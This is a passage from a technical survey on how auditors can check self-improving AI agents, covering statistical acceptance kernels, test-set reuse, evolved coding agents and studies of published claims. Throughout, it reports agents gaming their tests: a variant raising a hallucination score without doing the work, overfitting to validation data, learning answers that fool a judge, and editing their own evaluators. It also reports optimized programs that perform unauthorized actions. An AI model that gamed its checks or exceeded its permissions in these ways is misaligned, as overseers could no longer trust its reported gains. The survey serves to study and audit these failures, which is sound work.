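| 100 | 0.0003% | about 2,540 |
| 1,000 | 0.000003% | about 3,460 |

The number of tasks needed for a single test grows slowly, by about 920 each time k increases tenfold. But if every test uses new tasks, 200 tests need about 485,000 bugs with known repairs. Sharper inequalities reduce these numbers, but they still grow.

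The acceptance test in *PACE* (2026) controls the error of each decision separately but does not bound the error over the whole run. The paper reports that a correction across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. Forgoing this correction may be sensible for a developer, but it leaves an auditor with no limit on how many useless changes the 200th version contains.

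### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Statistical Gödel Machine, which keeps the Gödel machine's cycle of proposal and approval but replaces the proof with a statistical test under an error budget.

1. The improver proposes a change, such as a new training setting.
2. The kernel screens the change with a few cheap paired runs of the old and new versions. If the result looks poor, it rejects the change and spends none of the error budget.
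3. Otherwise it opens confirmation number k, with share αₖ, and collects new paired results.
4. It accepts the change only if the confirmation test passes at level αₖ.

Because k counts confirmations and not rounds, a promising change that first appears in round 30 still gets the largest share.

The default test works like a series of bets. The kernel starts with a stake of 1 and bets, say, 20% of it on the new version in each comparison. A win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the change is useless, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. The kernel accepts the change when the stake reaches that value, and it can check after every comparison without weakening the guarantee. With α₁ = 2.5%, the stake must reach 40, which takes at least 21 wins.

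The probability that the kernel ever accepts a change with no true gain is at most α, even over an unlimited series of changes. This guarantee requires scores within known limits and independent confirmation results. The kernel must also finalize the candidate before it collects those results.

An auditor would still have to read the algorithm. In the first version of the paper, the stake carries over from one candidate to the next. A very good change could therefore leave the stake so high that the test accepts a harmful one right after it, which would break the guarantee. In the revised paper's simulations, the stake resets to 1 for each candidate.

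The first version's results on real learning tasks have also not held up well. It reported a certified gain of 5.51 percentage points on CIFAR-100, an image-recognition benchmark, from 30 pairs of training runs. Hoeffding's inequality could not have certified this gain if differences can lie anywhere between −100 and +100 points, because at the 10% level it subtracts 39 points from the average. The certificate must depend on a narrower range or another test. The revision reports a gain of 1.54 points and no longer counts as certified two other acceptances, on a simpler image benchmark and a lunar-landing game.

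One rejected change shows why confirmation is useful. It altered the training of another image model and looked 2.9 points better in four screening runs, but was 4.0 points worse in twelve confirmation runs. The confirmation runs were also longer, so luck may explain only part of the reversal.

In the revision, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each of four settings. Testing every change at the 5% level produced at least one false acceptance in 3.4–4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15–0.2% under the shared budget. When the largest real improvements won 62.5% of comparisons, the budgeted kernel accepted 5.0 improvements per run, compared with 5.4 under the 5% test, and used 20% more data. When they won 55%, it accepted 0.32 per run, compared with 1.30.

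Part of this loss comes from a cap of 512 comparisons per confirmation. If a change wins 55% of comparisons, the test detects the improvement 24% of the time at the first confirmation, 4.6% at the tenth and 1.0% at the fortieth. Even the best possible test would detect it only 62%, 15% and 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in this model, a kernel of this kind with such a cap accepts only finitely many changes, however many real improvements the improver finds. If a system has stopped changing, an auditor should therefore check whether its kernel could still detect a useful change.

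### One test set, used many times

Few developers can supply new tasks for every test. Wu and colleagues let the kernel draw a new random sample from a fixed pool each time, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. Reusing the same test set creates a further problem, because the improver designs later changes in response to earlier scores on the same tasks.

Blum and Hardt showed in 2015 how much damage this feedback can do. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 200 sets of random answers. By luck, the best set scores about 54%. The submitter can do better by reversing every set that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote over all 200. The combined answers score about 64% on the test but would still get only about 50% of new questions right. A correction based only on the number of submissions, 201, does not account for this, because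 the last submission depends on the earlier scores.

Two methods from 2015 limit the feedback. The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns a slightly randomized held-out score, which it can do only a limited number of times. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only when a submission beats the best earlier one by a set margin.

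Ordinary research does much less damage than this attack. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. The models' accuracy was 11–14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to harder images. Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting in most of them.

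In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the possible explanation that successful strategies are short. One AI agent developed a model using validation scores. A second agent then received the training data and a summary of the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments), but not the validation data. Across eight datasets, the second agent largely matched the first agent's performance. A summary this short can hold very little information about individual validation examples.

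The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on new data. An auditor should therefore not infer from the ImageNet and Kaggle results that a self-modifying system is safe from overfitting, especially if it can read its own test.

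Bertran and colleagues also tried a stricter Ladder, in which the agent learns only whether each model beats the best so far. These agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. The restriction greatly reduces the number of versions that the statistics must cover. The bug-repairing agent could write any of about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ scaffolds. But if its other inputs and random numbers are fixed and it learns only "yes" or "no" from the test, each history of answers leads to one scaffold. With 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can arise from about 14 million histories. For 5,000 validation examples, this gives an error margin of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the first model.

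### REUSE

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes REUSE, a method that bases its acceptance rule on the same count of histories. In each round the improver proposes up to K candidates, and the kernel compares them with the current version on a fixed test set.

For each candidate, the kernel counts the tasks on which only the candidate succeeds (wins) and those on which only the current version succeeds (losses). It then calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce at least that many wins. For 15 wins and 5 losses, this probability is about 2%.

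Next, the kernel compares this probability with the candidate's share of the error budget. Before round t, a system that has already accepted p changes could have any of C(t−1, p)·Kᵖ histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds with an acceptance. REUSE gives each comparison the share

δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹].

The shares for all rounds, histories and candidates add up to at most α. The kernel uses half of each share for the coin test and half to calculate a lower limit on the gain. If several candidates pass, it accepts the one with the largest measured gain. It sends the improver only the identity of the accepted candidate, if any, and keeps the scores secret.

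Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change in the whole run is a true improvement. This holds for any improver if the test tasks are a random sample independent of the starting system, the development data and the improver's randomness, and if the improver learns nothing about the test set except the kernel's decisions.

The test can eventually require more wins than a candidate could achieve. With α = 5% and K = 8, a candidate in round 1 passes with 11 wins and no losses. In round 100, after three acceptances, it needs at least 53 wins even with no losses. If a kernel has 100 bugs and the current version already repairs 60, a candidate can win on at most 40, so the kernel could not accept another change at that stage. Some growth in the threshold is hard to avoid. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a related class of rules, an improver that sees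 only decisions can eventually force a false acceptance if the threshold grows too slowly.

In the experiments, a small language model adjusted a program that classifies forest types from map data. Each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round, and the true gains were measured on a separate set of 50,000 examples. Under the other rules, some modelled on existing self-improving systems, the model saw its test scores. These are the results of 30 runs per rule with 2,000 test examples.

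| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final true gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 by score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Each change tested at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% split equally over 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The 89 false acceptances make up 20.7% of the changes that the population search accepted, the highest rate in the study. REUSE had none. But false acceptances did little harm here. The simplest rule made 75 of them and still achieved the same final gain as REUSE, because its worst mistake lost only 0.89 points. The main benefit of REUSE in this experiment was knowing that each accepted change was a real improvement.

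Much of REUSE's large advantage over the equal split came from testing rarely. In these runs, the language model first improved a draft using 20,000 separate development examples, and REUSE tested the draft only once it had a clear lead on those examples. In ten further runs with the same settings, REUSE used the test set only about four times per run, so its budget hardly shrank. When Sun and colleagues instead tested one candidate in every round, REUSE accepted only 1.0 changes per run, fewer than the equal split. Testing rarely requires plenty of other data, so a developer of a coding agent would need a second large collection of bugs.

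The lower limits on the gains are also conservative. In the ten further runs, they added up to an average certified improvement of 0.74 points, compared with a true improvement of 6.38. Sun and colleagues describe a direct comparison of the final and first versions that can give a tighter limit. They have not yet tried the method on coding agents, where each test takes far more resources than classifying a row of data.

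### Checking the rule and its assumptions

An auditor with the kernel's code and a complete log can recalculate every share of the error budget, repeat every test from the stored results and confirm that the shares stay within the total. Rejected candidates count too, because their tests also used part of the budget. For the Statistical Gödel Machine, the auditor also needs evidence that each candidate was final before the kernel drew the confirmation tasks. A hash of the candidate in a tamper-evident log would provide this.

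If an operator restarts the process to get ten independent runs, each with its own 5% error budget, the chance that at least one run contains a false acceptance can be as high as 40%. If the operator then deploys the run with the best test score, the selection effect also applies to the choice among whole runs.

For REUSE, the auditor must also trace what the improver can learn about the test. A score in an error message would break the second assumption, and so would a notes file that lists the test bugs the agent failed. An operator can also leak information. Ganesan added search strategies by hand, and an operator who did this after studying the test scores would give the improver information that the budget does not cover.

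An auditor cannot verify from the log that the test tasks are independent of the system. If the test bugs come from public repositories, their repairs may have been in the language model's training data. The auditor can reduce this risk by using bugs reported after the model's training ended.

Both methods also assume that the mix of tasks stays similar after the system changes. Suppose a change raises the success rate on Python bugs by 10 points and lowers it on Java bugs by 20. If 80% of the test bugs are in Python, the change raises the overall success rate by 4 points, and a good test will accept it. But users who see the agent getting better at Python may trust it with more of their Java code. Once half of the bugs are in Java, the same change lowers the overall success rate by 5 points. An auditor can look for such shifts by comparing the test tasks with recent jobs and by recording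 results separately for each language.

Finally, the kernel's score has to measure what people want. Sun and colleagues leave controlling safety and cost to future work. If the bug-repairing agent fixes more bugs because it no longer asks before deleting files, the increase in bugs fixed is real, and a larger test set would only make the kernel more likely to accept the change.

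## Experiments on agents that rewrite themselves

REUSE and the Statistical Gödel Machine accept few changes, with a justification for each, but most experiments on self-rewriting agents use much looser rules. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own code and kept every version that could still edit code, even if it scored worse than the version it came from. Such experiments show how real systems change and where they go wrong, but they guarantee nothing about later versions.

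### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with one coding agent, which is a frozen language model with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. It then repeats the following cycle 80 times.

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. A high score raises an agent's chance and a large number of working children lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
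2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark tests and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent treats this proposal as a programming task and writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and the more promising agents on larger sets.
5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the system discards it.

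The agents cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so these and the tests form the kernel. This kernel requires only that a new version still works. Scores influence which versions have descendants.

The results date from 2025 and were obtained with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real Python issues that people had checked for solvability, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the final score may be lower on the full benchmark because agents were selected for their performance on the 50 tasks.

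The team also removed parts of the system to find out what each one contributed.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the starting agent as a fixed improver, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement did not require a better improver. The remaining 11 points are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team did not measure how much SWE-bench results varied between runs. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The team measured this variation only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

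The archive made the largest difference. The best agent on SWE-bench descends from two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A kernel that accepts only proven improvements would have rejected both. Keeping poor versions can therefore help the search escape dead ends, but it leaves an auditor with no assurance about any particular version.

The evolved scaffold did not always help a different model much. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. On Polyglot, it rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as evidence of general improvement, but the Polyglot gain is only about one point. If a supplier replaces the model inside a self-modifying agent, an auditor should ask for new tests of the scaffold.

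The team found no harmful behaviour in the agents. In a side experiment on reducing hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up), one variant raised its score without doing the intended work.

### Hyperagents and the editable improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same agent solves the tasks and edits its own code. Its designers assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. That assumption is reasonable for coding tasks, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers does not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

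Hyperagents, the successor, therefore has a task agent, which does the work, and a separate meta agent, which makes the improvements. Both belong to one program, and the meta agent may rewrite any of it, including its own code. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times and report these median scores on held-out tasks.

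| Version of the system | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting score of 0.0 for paper review is misleading because the agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. Hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant in either domain. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it improved from 0.084 to 0.267, about as much as its predecessor did.

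The team used a score called imp@50 to measure how well a meta agent improves other agents. A fixed meta agent gets 50 attempts to produce better task agents, and imp@50 is the gain in test performance from the first task agent to the best new one, which the team selects on validation tasks. They gave meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards the new task of improving an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

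The median imp@50 was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the evolved hyperagents. It was 0.620 when only the evolved meta agent was transferred and 0.100 when only the task agent was. Comparing the original and evolved meta agents is a swap test, since both started from the same task agent with the same budget. The result is good evidence that the improver had become better at this kind of work. But the first task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so the test partly measures whether an improver can fix that format.

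The paper reports p < 0.05 for the advantage of the evolved hyperagents, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, an exact two-sided version of this test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so the reported value must come from a one-sided test or an approximation. The advantage is so large that this hardly matters here, but it would matter for a closer result.

The head start did not last when the meta agents could continue to change. After 200 iterations, systems that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and systems that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that is not significant. The evolved improver apparently saved time at the beginning without leading to a clearly better result. A few hundred iterations are also too few to show which side of the stationarity dichotomy applies, that is, whether performance levels off or keeps improving steadily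 without a ceiling.

The meta agents' code shows some of what they had learned. They had written software to track scores across generations, and a memory to store conclusions and plans. One entry recorded that an overcorrected prompt had led the agent to accept 94% of papers, along with a plan for stricter rejection criteria. Like the bug-repairing agent's notes, this memory belongs in a kernel audit. In a preliminary experiment, the team also let the system change how it chooses parents, which moves part of the kernel into the editable program.

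### What happens to permission checks

None of these scores measures whether an agent still respects permissions. A different team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), measured this directly in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that must check whether each request is authorized. The programs handle login sessions, file access, tool approval and user consent, and permissions change between requests.

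Every program starts out correct. In each generation, a fixed language model writes two new versions of the program, aiming to make it more efficient or easier to read. The kernel tests these and the current version, then chooses which one to run. Hidden tests record what the program actually does. A program that refuses every request counts as incorrect because it fails to do permitted work.

Such a program can go wrong by adopting an optimization that passes every test. Instead of checking permission on every request, it stores the answer and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes, which uses less computation. The service then introduces delegated permission, so one person's access can depend on another's. When the second person loses access, the version number of the first person's token stays the same, and the program keeps relying on the stored answer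 even though the authorization has ended. The original program still works correctly because it checks every request.

The team did 72 runs, 24 with each of three models, and introduced dependencies of this kind after four generations. All the programs had passed every earlier test. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized performed unauthorized actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to fail to do permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct.

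Further editing soon produced safe programs, but the kernel did not always run them. This depended on whether it used the old test results or retested programs under the new rules. The team varied this choice separately for the program the model edits next and the program the kernel runs.

| Results used for the program to edit | Results used for the program to run | Unsafe final programs (of 72) | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
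|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Old | Current | 0 | 2 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 |

Testing programs again before running them restored safe behaviour almost completely. Retesting only the program to edit left the unsafe programs running.

The same problem arose with software from existing self-improving systems. The team combined the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection functions with the controller of OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code. In 22 of 48 runs, old scores kept the same unsafe program selected up to iteration 100, although the archive also contained a correct one. When the team updated the scores in a matched comparison that ended at iteration 60, all 48 selected programs passed the original tests. Three were still unsafe on new combinations of events, so updating the scores could not make up for gaps in the tests.

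An unsafe program can also stay in use when the rules have not changed. The bug-repairing agent's kernel keeps the current version unless the new one beats it, so it can detect that the current version is unsafe and still keep running it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair the same 42 unsafe programs. Both of GPT's proposals failed in 6 cases, and both of Sonnet's in 8. Keeping the current version left the program unsafe in all 14 cases, whereas going back to the original program restored safe behaviour in all 14.

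An auditor should find out what the kernel runs when every candidate fails. An earlier version is a safe choice only if it passes the current tests. In one experiment, a rule change invalidated every earlier program, and the kernel had to stop running them until the model produced a valid repair.

Whether a repair succeeds also depends on which version of the program the model edits. In another experiment, three weaker models worked on those 42 unsafe programs for six generations. When they edited the current version, 14 programs remained unsafe at the end, compared with one when they edited the original. The difference varied considerably between models and was largest for Qwen3 Coder.

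These precautions did not prevent useful optimization. In the main study of 288 sets of matched runs, the final programs were all fully correct when the kernel either applied the full tests from the start or could return to an earlier version that passed the current tests. These programs also used on average over 43% fewer computing resources, not counting those used for testing. For a program that runs only briefly, testing could use more resources than the optimization saves.

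This is the clearest of these experiments on behavioural stability, but it covers a favourable situation in which the original program is correct, the permissions are stated exactly, and the tests are correct for the cases they cover. The team also chose dependencies that no earlier test covered, so the 22 failures out of 24 don't show how often optimization breaks permission checks in practice.

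Safety can also weaken without any edit to a permission check. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues studied agents that change their models, memories, tools or workflows. They found that safety training can lose its effect as an agent accumulates memories, and that agents can introduce security flaws when they create and reuse tools. Checking that the weights are frozen would not detect either problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) investigates another risk, that corrupted benchmark data can influence an agent's successors.

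### A judge that accepts convincing errors

A kernel with a faulty evaluator can select for the fault. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small language model that judged its own answers to school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, judged them without seeing the solutions, and was then trained to produce answers like the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 other problems against the true solutions.

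The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The model had learned to make wrong answers more convincing. On a smaller set of problems, the share of wrong answers accepted by a frozen copy of the original judge also rose, from 65% to 89%, so keeping the judge fixed in a kernel probably would not have prevented the problem. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate stayed about the same and accuracy rose by three points, which suggests that the judge's rewards caused the rise in acceptance.

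The size of the effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If its accuracy is a, then

acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − a,

because the acceptance rate cannot exceed 1. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning first. When models could reason, their accuracy was 76–88% before training, and the final gap was only 9–13 points. The danger is greatest on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where a developer may have the most use for self-improvement.

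The effect also varies between runs. With another model, Gemma 3 12B, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A single run with no rise is therefore weak evidence that a training procedure is safe.

Adding judges helped less than one might expect. When three judges from different model families all had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. When Zhou trained the model against all three judges together, it learned to satisfy all of them.

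Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was judging worked much better, and it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. In a related method, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and training produced no inflation. This approach requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can compare exactly. On programming tasks, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Even a good judge of this kind did not make the model more accurate.

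### 123 rounds with a robot

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a longer failure. Coding agents wrote programs and skills for a simulated household robot, and could find and install vision or planning models for it. People could repair the harness (the tests, evaluators, memory and description of the robot) but could not write skills. The target task, putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, took about fifteen steps.

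The agents made some progress. Once the evaluator correctly reported that the condiments were out of view, an agent asked for a model that could choose new viewpoints, found a bug in it and used it to build a working search skill. But the robot never completed the fridge task in 123 rounds, even though changes kept passing the tests. In the last twenty rounds, it failed at the same steps every time.

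One cause was that the evaluator's designers had defined reachability incorrectly. The evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the arm. The agent's approach skill learned to park the robot so that the object lay on the surface of this sphere. In hundreds of recorded successes, the object was within a millimetre of this limit, but the arm could not complete the grasps that followed.

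The acceptance tests also had statistical faults. When the old version already succeeded in every fresh test, the required improvement was zero. About two dozen changes passed this way after fixing only recorded failures that the agent had already seen. When the team repeated comparisons in which the old and new versions had differed, nearly half of the differences disappeared.

Even a real improvement could have almost no effect on the whole task. If an accepted change raises the reliability of one step by Δp, the success rate of the whole task rises by

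(chance of reaching the step) × Δp × (chance of finishing afterwards).

Suppose the robot gets far enough to try the grasp in 2% of attempts and completes the task after 10% of successful grasps. Making the grasp 50 percentage points more reliable then raises overall success by only 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. In round 118, a better grasp won repeated comparisons on new scenes, including a held-out task, but the robot completed no task in the next five rounds. An auditor should therefore check performance on the whole task as well as on the part that a change was meant to improve.

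Software faults kept some of the agent's requests for new models from reaching the component that handled them, but the system's memory recorded these requests as failed attempts. The agent then declined to repeat them. A log should record whether a change failed its test or was never tested.

People repaired the harness, which was meant to stay fixed, 113 times, about twice as often as the tests accepted a change to the robot's skills. Wang concludes that the harness, rather than the agent's ability, limited progress. The examples make this plausible, but the evidence comes from a single long run without a control, and the team also changed the language model or its settings twice. Wang proposes experiments to test the explanations separately.

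Outside simulation, an evaluator's mistake can damage objects or wear out the robot. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, warn that even an automatic check of whether a grasp succeeded can miss what its sensors do not detect. Training can then reinforce the error, so the robot repeats it on real hardware. They also find that published physical experiments have not yet isolated any gain from recursion, in which a better improver helps produce its own next improvement.

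The longest runs here, 200 iterations in Hyperagents, are short for judging long-term stability. If a system completes 100 rounds without a failure, and failures are independent and equally likely in every round, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per round at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the next 100 rounds would have about a 95% chance of at least one failure. The rate may also change over time, because each round changes the system and the environment can change too. The failures in these experiments give auditors specific faults to look for, but completing tens or hundreds of rounds without a failure does not establish that a system is stable in general.

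## What published studies of self-improvement have measured

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined the full text of 114 studies of self-improving systems and compared what each team claimed with what it had tested. Most teams had tested whether their final system was better than the first. Far fewer had tested whether the self-improvement loop would work a second time, or whether the improver itself had got better.

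### The sample and the coding

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. They found 173 records, 106 of them posted since 1 September. They kept studies in which researchers had built and run a loop that proposes and retains changes, and had claimed some improvement, including studies whose loops failed. In 90 of the 114 remaining studies, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving. The counts below refer to these 90 unless stated otherwise.

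The team recorded 30 items per study, such as whether the test tasks had also served to choose between versions. A language model first proposed a code for each item and cited the relevant passage. A person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.87 for whether researchers had tested at least two full runs, but 0.36 for whether the test tasks had played no part in selection.

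A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which codes were the person's, and agreed with the person in 174. The team then clarified its rules and recoded the affected items, again with a model's help. For 85 of the 114 studies, no person has checked most of the individual codes. A separate human coder did, however, assess all the comparisons between improvers.

### Five claims and their evidence

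| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies reporting the central test |
|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final version beats the first | Both versions tested on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and an independent grader | 54 of 90 (60%) used tasks unused for selection |
| Accumulation: performance builds up over the rounds | Independent tests of the retained versions along the way | 27 of the 45 making the claim (60%) |
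| Repeatability: the loop works when run again | Independent tests of two or more full runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Better improver: later improvers produce better successors | A swap test | 4 of the 26 making the claim (15%) |
| Compounding: the improver's gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with total cost | Not counted |

These claims are not successive stages that every system must reach. Many useful systems satisfy the first three with a fixed improver. A team that claims only a better product needs only the evidence in the first row.

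The product claim closely matches generalization stability, and the compounding claim relates to bounded growth. None of the five claims concerns behavioural stability, so a study could meet every requirement in the table without testing whether the agent still acts within its permissions.

### Tests of the final product

By a loose standard, 81 of the 90 studies (90%) tested their product on tasks beyond those used for development. But 14 of the 81 also used the test tasks to make some choice, such as which checkpoint to report. Another 5 used held-out tasks for only part of their main result, and 8 did not state how the test tasks related to the loop. Excluding these 27 leaves the 54 studies in the table.

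Even 60% is probably too high for the share of studies that tested the product. In the human-coded sample of 22 of the 90 studies, the share was 45% (10 studies) after the third reader's decisions. For the overall share to be 60%, it would have to be 65% (44 studies) among the other 68. The share for audited reruns of the loop was also lower in the sample, at 14% rather than 22%. The sample is too small to make either figure precise, but product tests were still clearly more common in it than reruns.

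Only 33 of the 90 studies (37%) compared their self-improvement loop with a baseline that had the same compute budget but no recursive updates. For the bug-repairing agent, this baseline could be the original version making many attempts at each bug and submitting the best one. If the original version did as well as the evolved agent, the extra computation would explain the gain.

In 24 of the 114 studies, their own data show gains during development that an outside test confirmed only partly or not at all. For example, the Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent, rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used to evolve it, while its scaffold gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference. In ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart traces, the error rate on the feedback data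 fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. The gains on external benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores on three of the seven benchmarks fell.

The 24 cases are not a failure rate. For 64 of the 90 studies, the published results do not allow the comparison at all.

### When two graders share an error

Held-out tasks protect against lucky scores, but they don't help if the auditor's grader makes the same mistakes as the kernel's. Suppose the bug-repairing agent's kernel uses a language model to judge patches, and this judge overrates patches that come with a confident explanation. Let u be a version's true success rate and b the amount by which the judge overrates it. The auditor's grader shares a fraction λ of this bias. Leaving out random noise,

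kernel's score = u + b

auditor's score = u + λb.

Subtracting the first version's score from the last version's gives

gain the auditor measures − true gain = λ × (increase in b).

In a hypothetical example, the agent repairs 60% of bugs throughout, but each of 12 accepted changes makes its explanations slightly more persuasive and raises b by one point. The true gain is zero, but the kernel records a gain of 12 points, and an auditor with λ = 0.5 measures a gain of 6 points, even on previously unused bugs. Testing on more bugs would only make the auditor more confident of the wrong answer.

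Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee that λ is zero. In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a precedent from software engineering, in which Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than expected.

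An auditor can estimate λ only with a reference whose errors are unrelated to b, such as tests that run the patched code. The choice of reference can change a result. In MASS, a single model acted as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Scores from model judges rose, but scores on two benchmarks with executable tests fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its own graders, the evolved theorem prover no longer beat a human-engineered one when the researchers removed the system's own grader from the panel (4.03 against 4.08).

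The formula assumes that bias adds to the score and that λ is the same for every version. Real graders are unlikely to meet both assumptions, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a correction.

In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of these studies report no fixed external reference for those changes. A system without such a reference lacks the one part that a kernel must hold fixed.

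### The swap test

A better final product does not show that the improver got better. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the bug-repairing agent first repairs 40 out of 100 held-out bugs, and its original improver brings it to 44 with 20 proposals. Many rounds later, the agent repairs 50, and its heavily rewritten improver brings it to 60, also with 20 proposals. The gain has grown from 4 points to 10, but the changes to the improver may not be the reason.

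But the agent has meanwhile acquired a tool that runs each failing test separately and keeps detailed logs. With those logs, any improver can easily find useful changes. A swap test checks this by giving both improvers the same starting agent and the same budget. It could produce the following results.

| Starting agent | After the original improver | After the later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, repairs 40 | 44 | 44 |
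| Later agent, repairs 50 | 60 | 60 |

In this case the improver has not improved, even though the agent repairs 20 more bugs than it did at the start. If the later improver had brought the original agent to 49, it would have done 5 points better than the original improver did with the same agent. The original run looks the same in both cases, because it pairs the original improver only with the original agent and the later improver only with the later agent.

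An agent's improver may also seem to be getting worse while it is getting better, because an agent that already repairs 95 bugs has little left to gain.

Chen and colleagues prove that more runs of the same loop would not settle the matter. Let g(s, I) be the expected gain when improver I works on an agent in state s, and suppose the state determines the improver, so that I = φ(s). Every gain that anyone observes then has the form g(s, φ(s)). Now imagine a world in which the improver makes no difference, with

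g′(s, I) = g(s, φ(s)) for every improver I.

This world produces exactly the same data as the real one, however often the loop runs and wherever it starts. Telling them apart requires running an improver on a state it would not normally meet. Picking two agents with equal scores doesn't solve the problem either, because one may be much easier to improve than the other.

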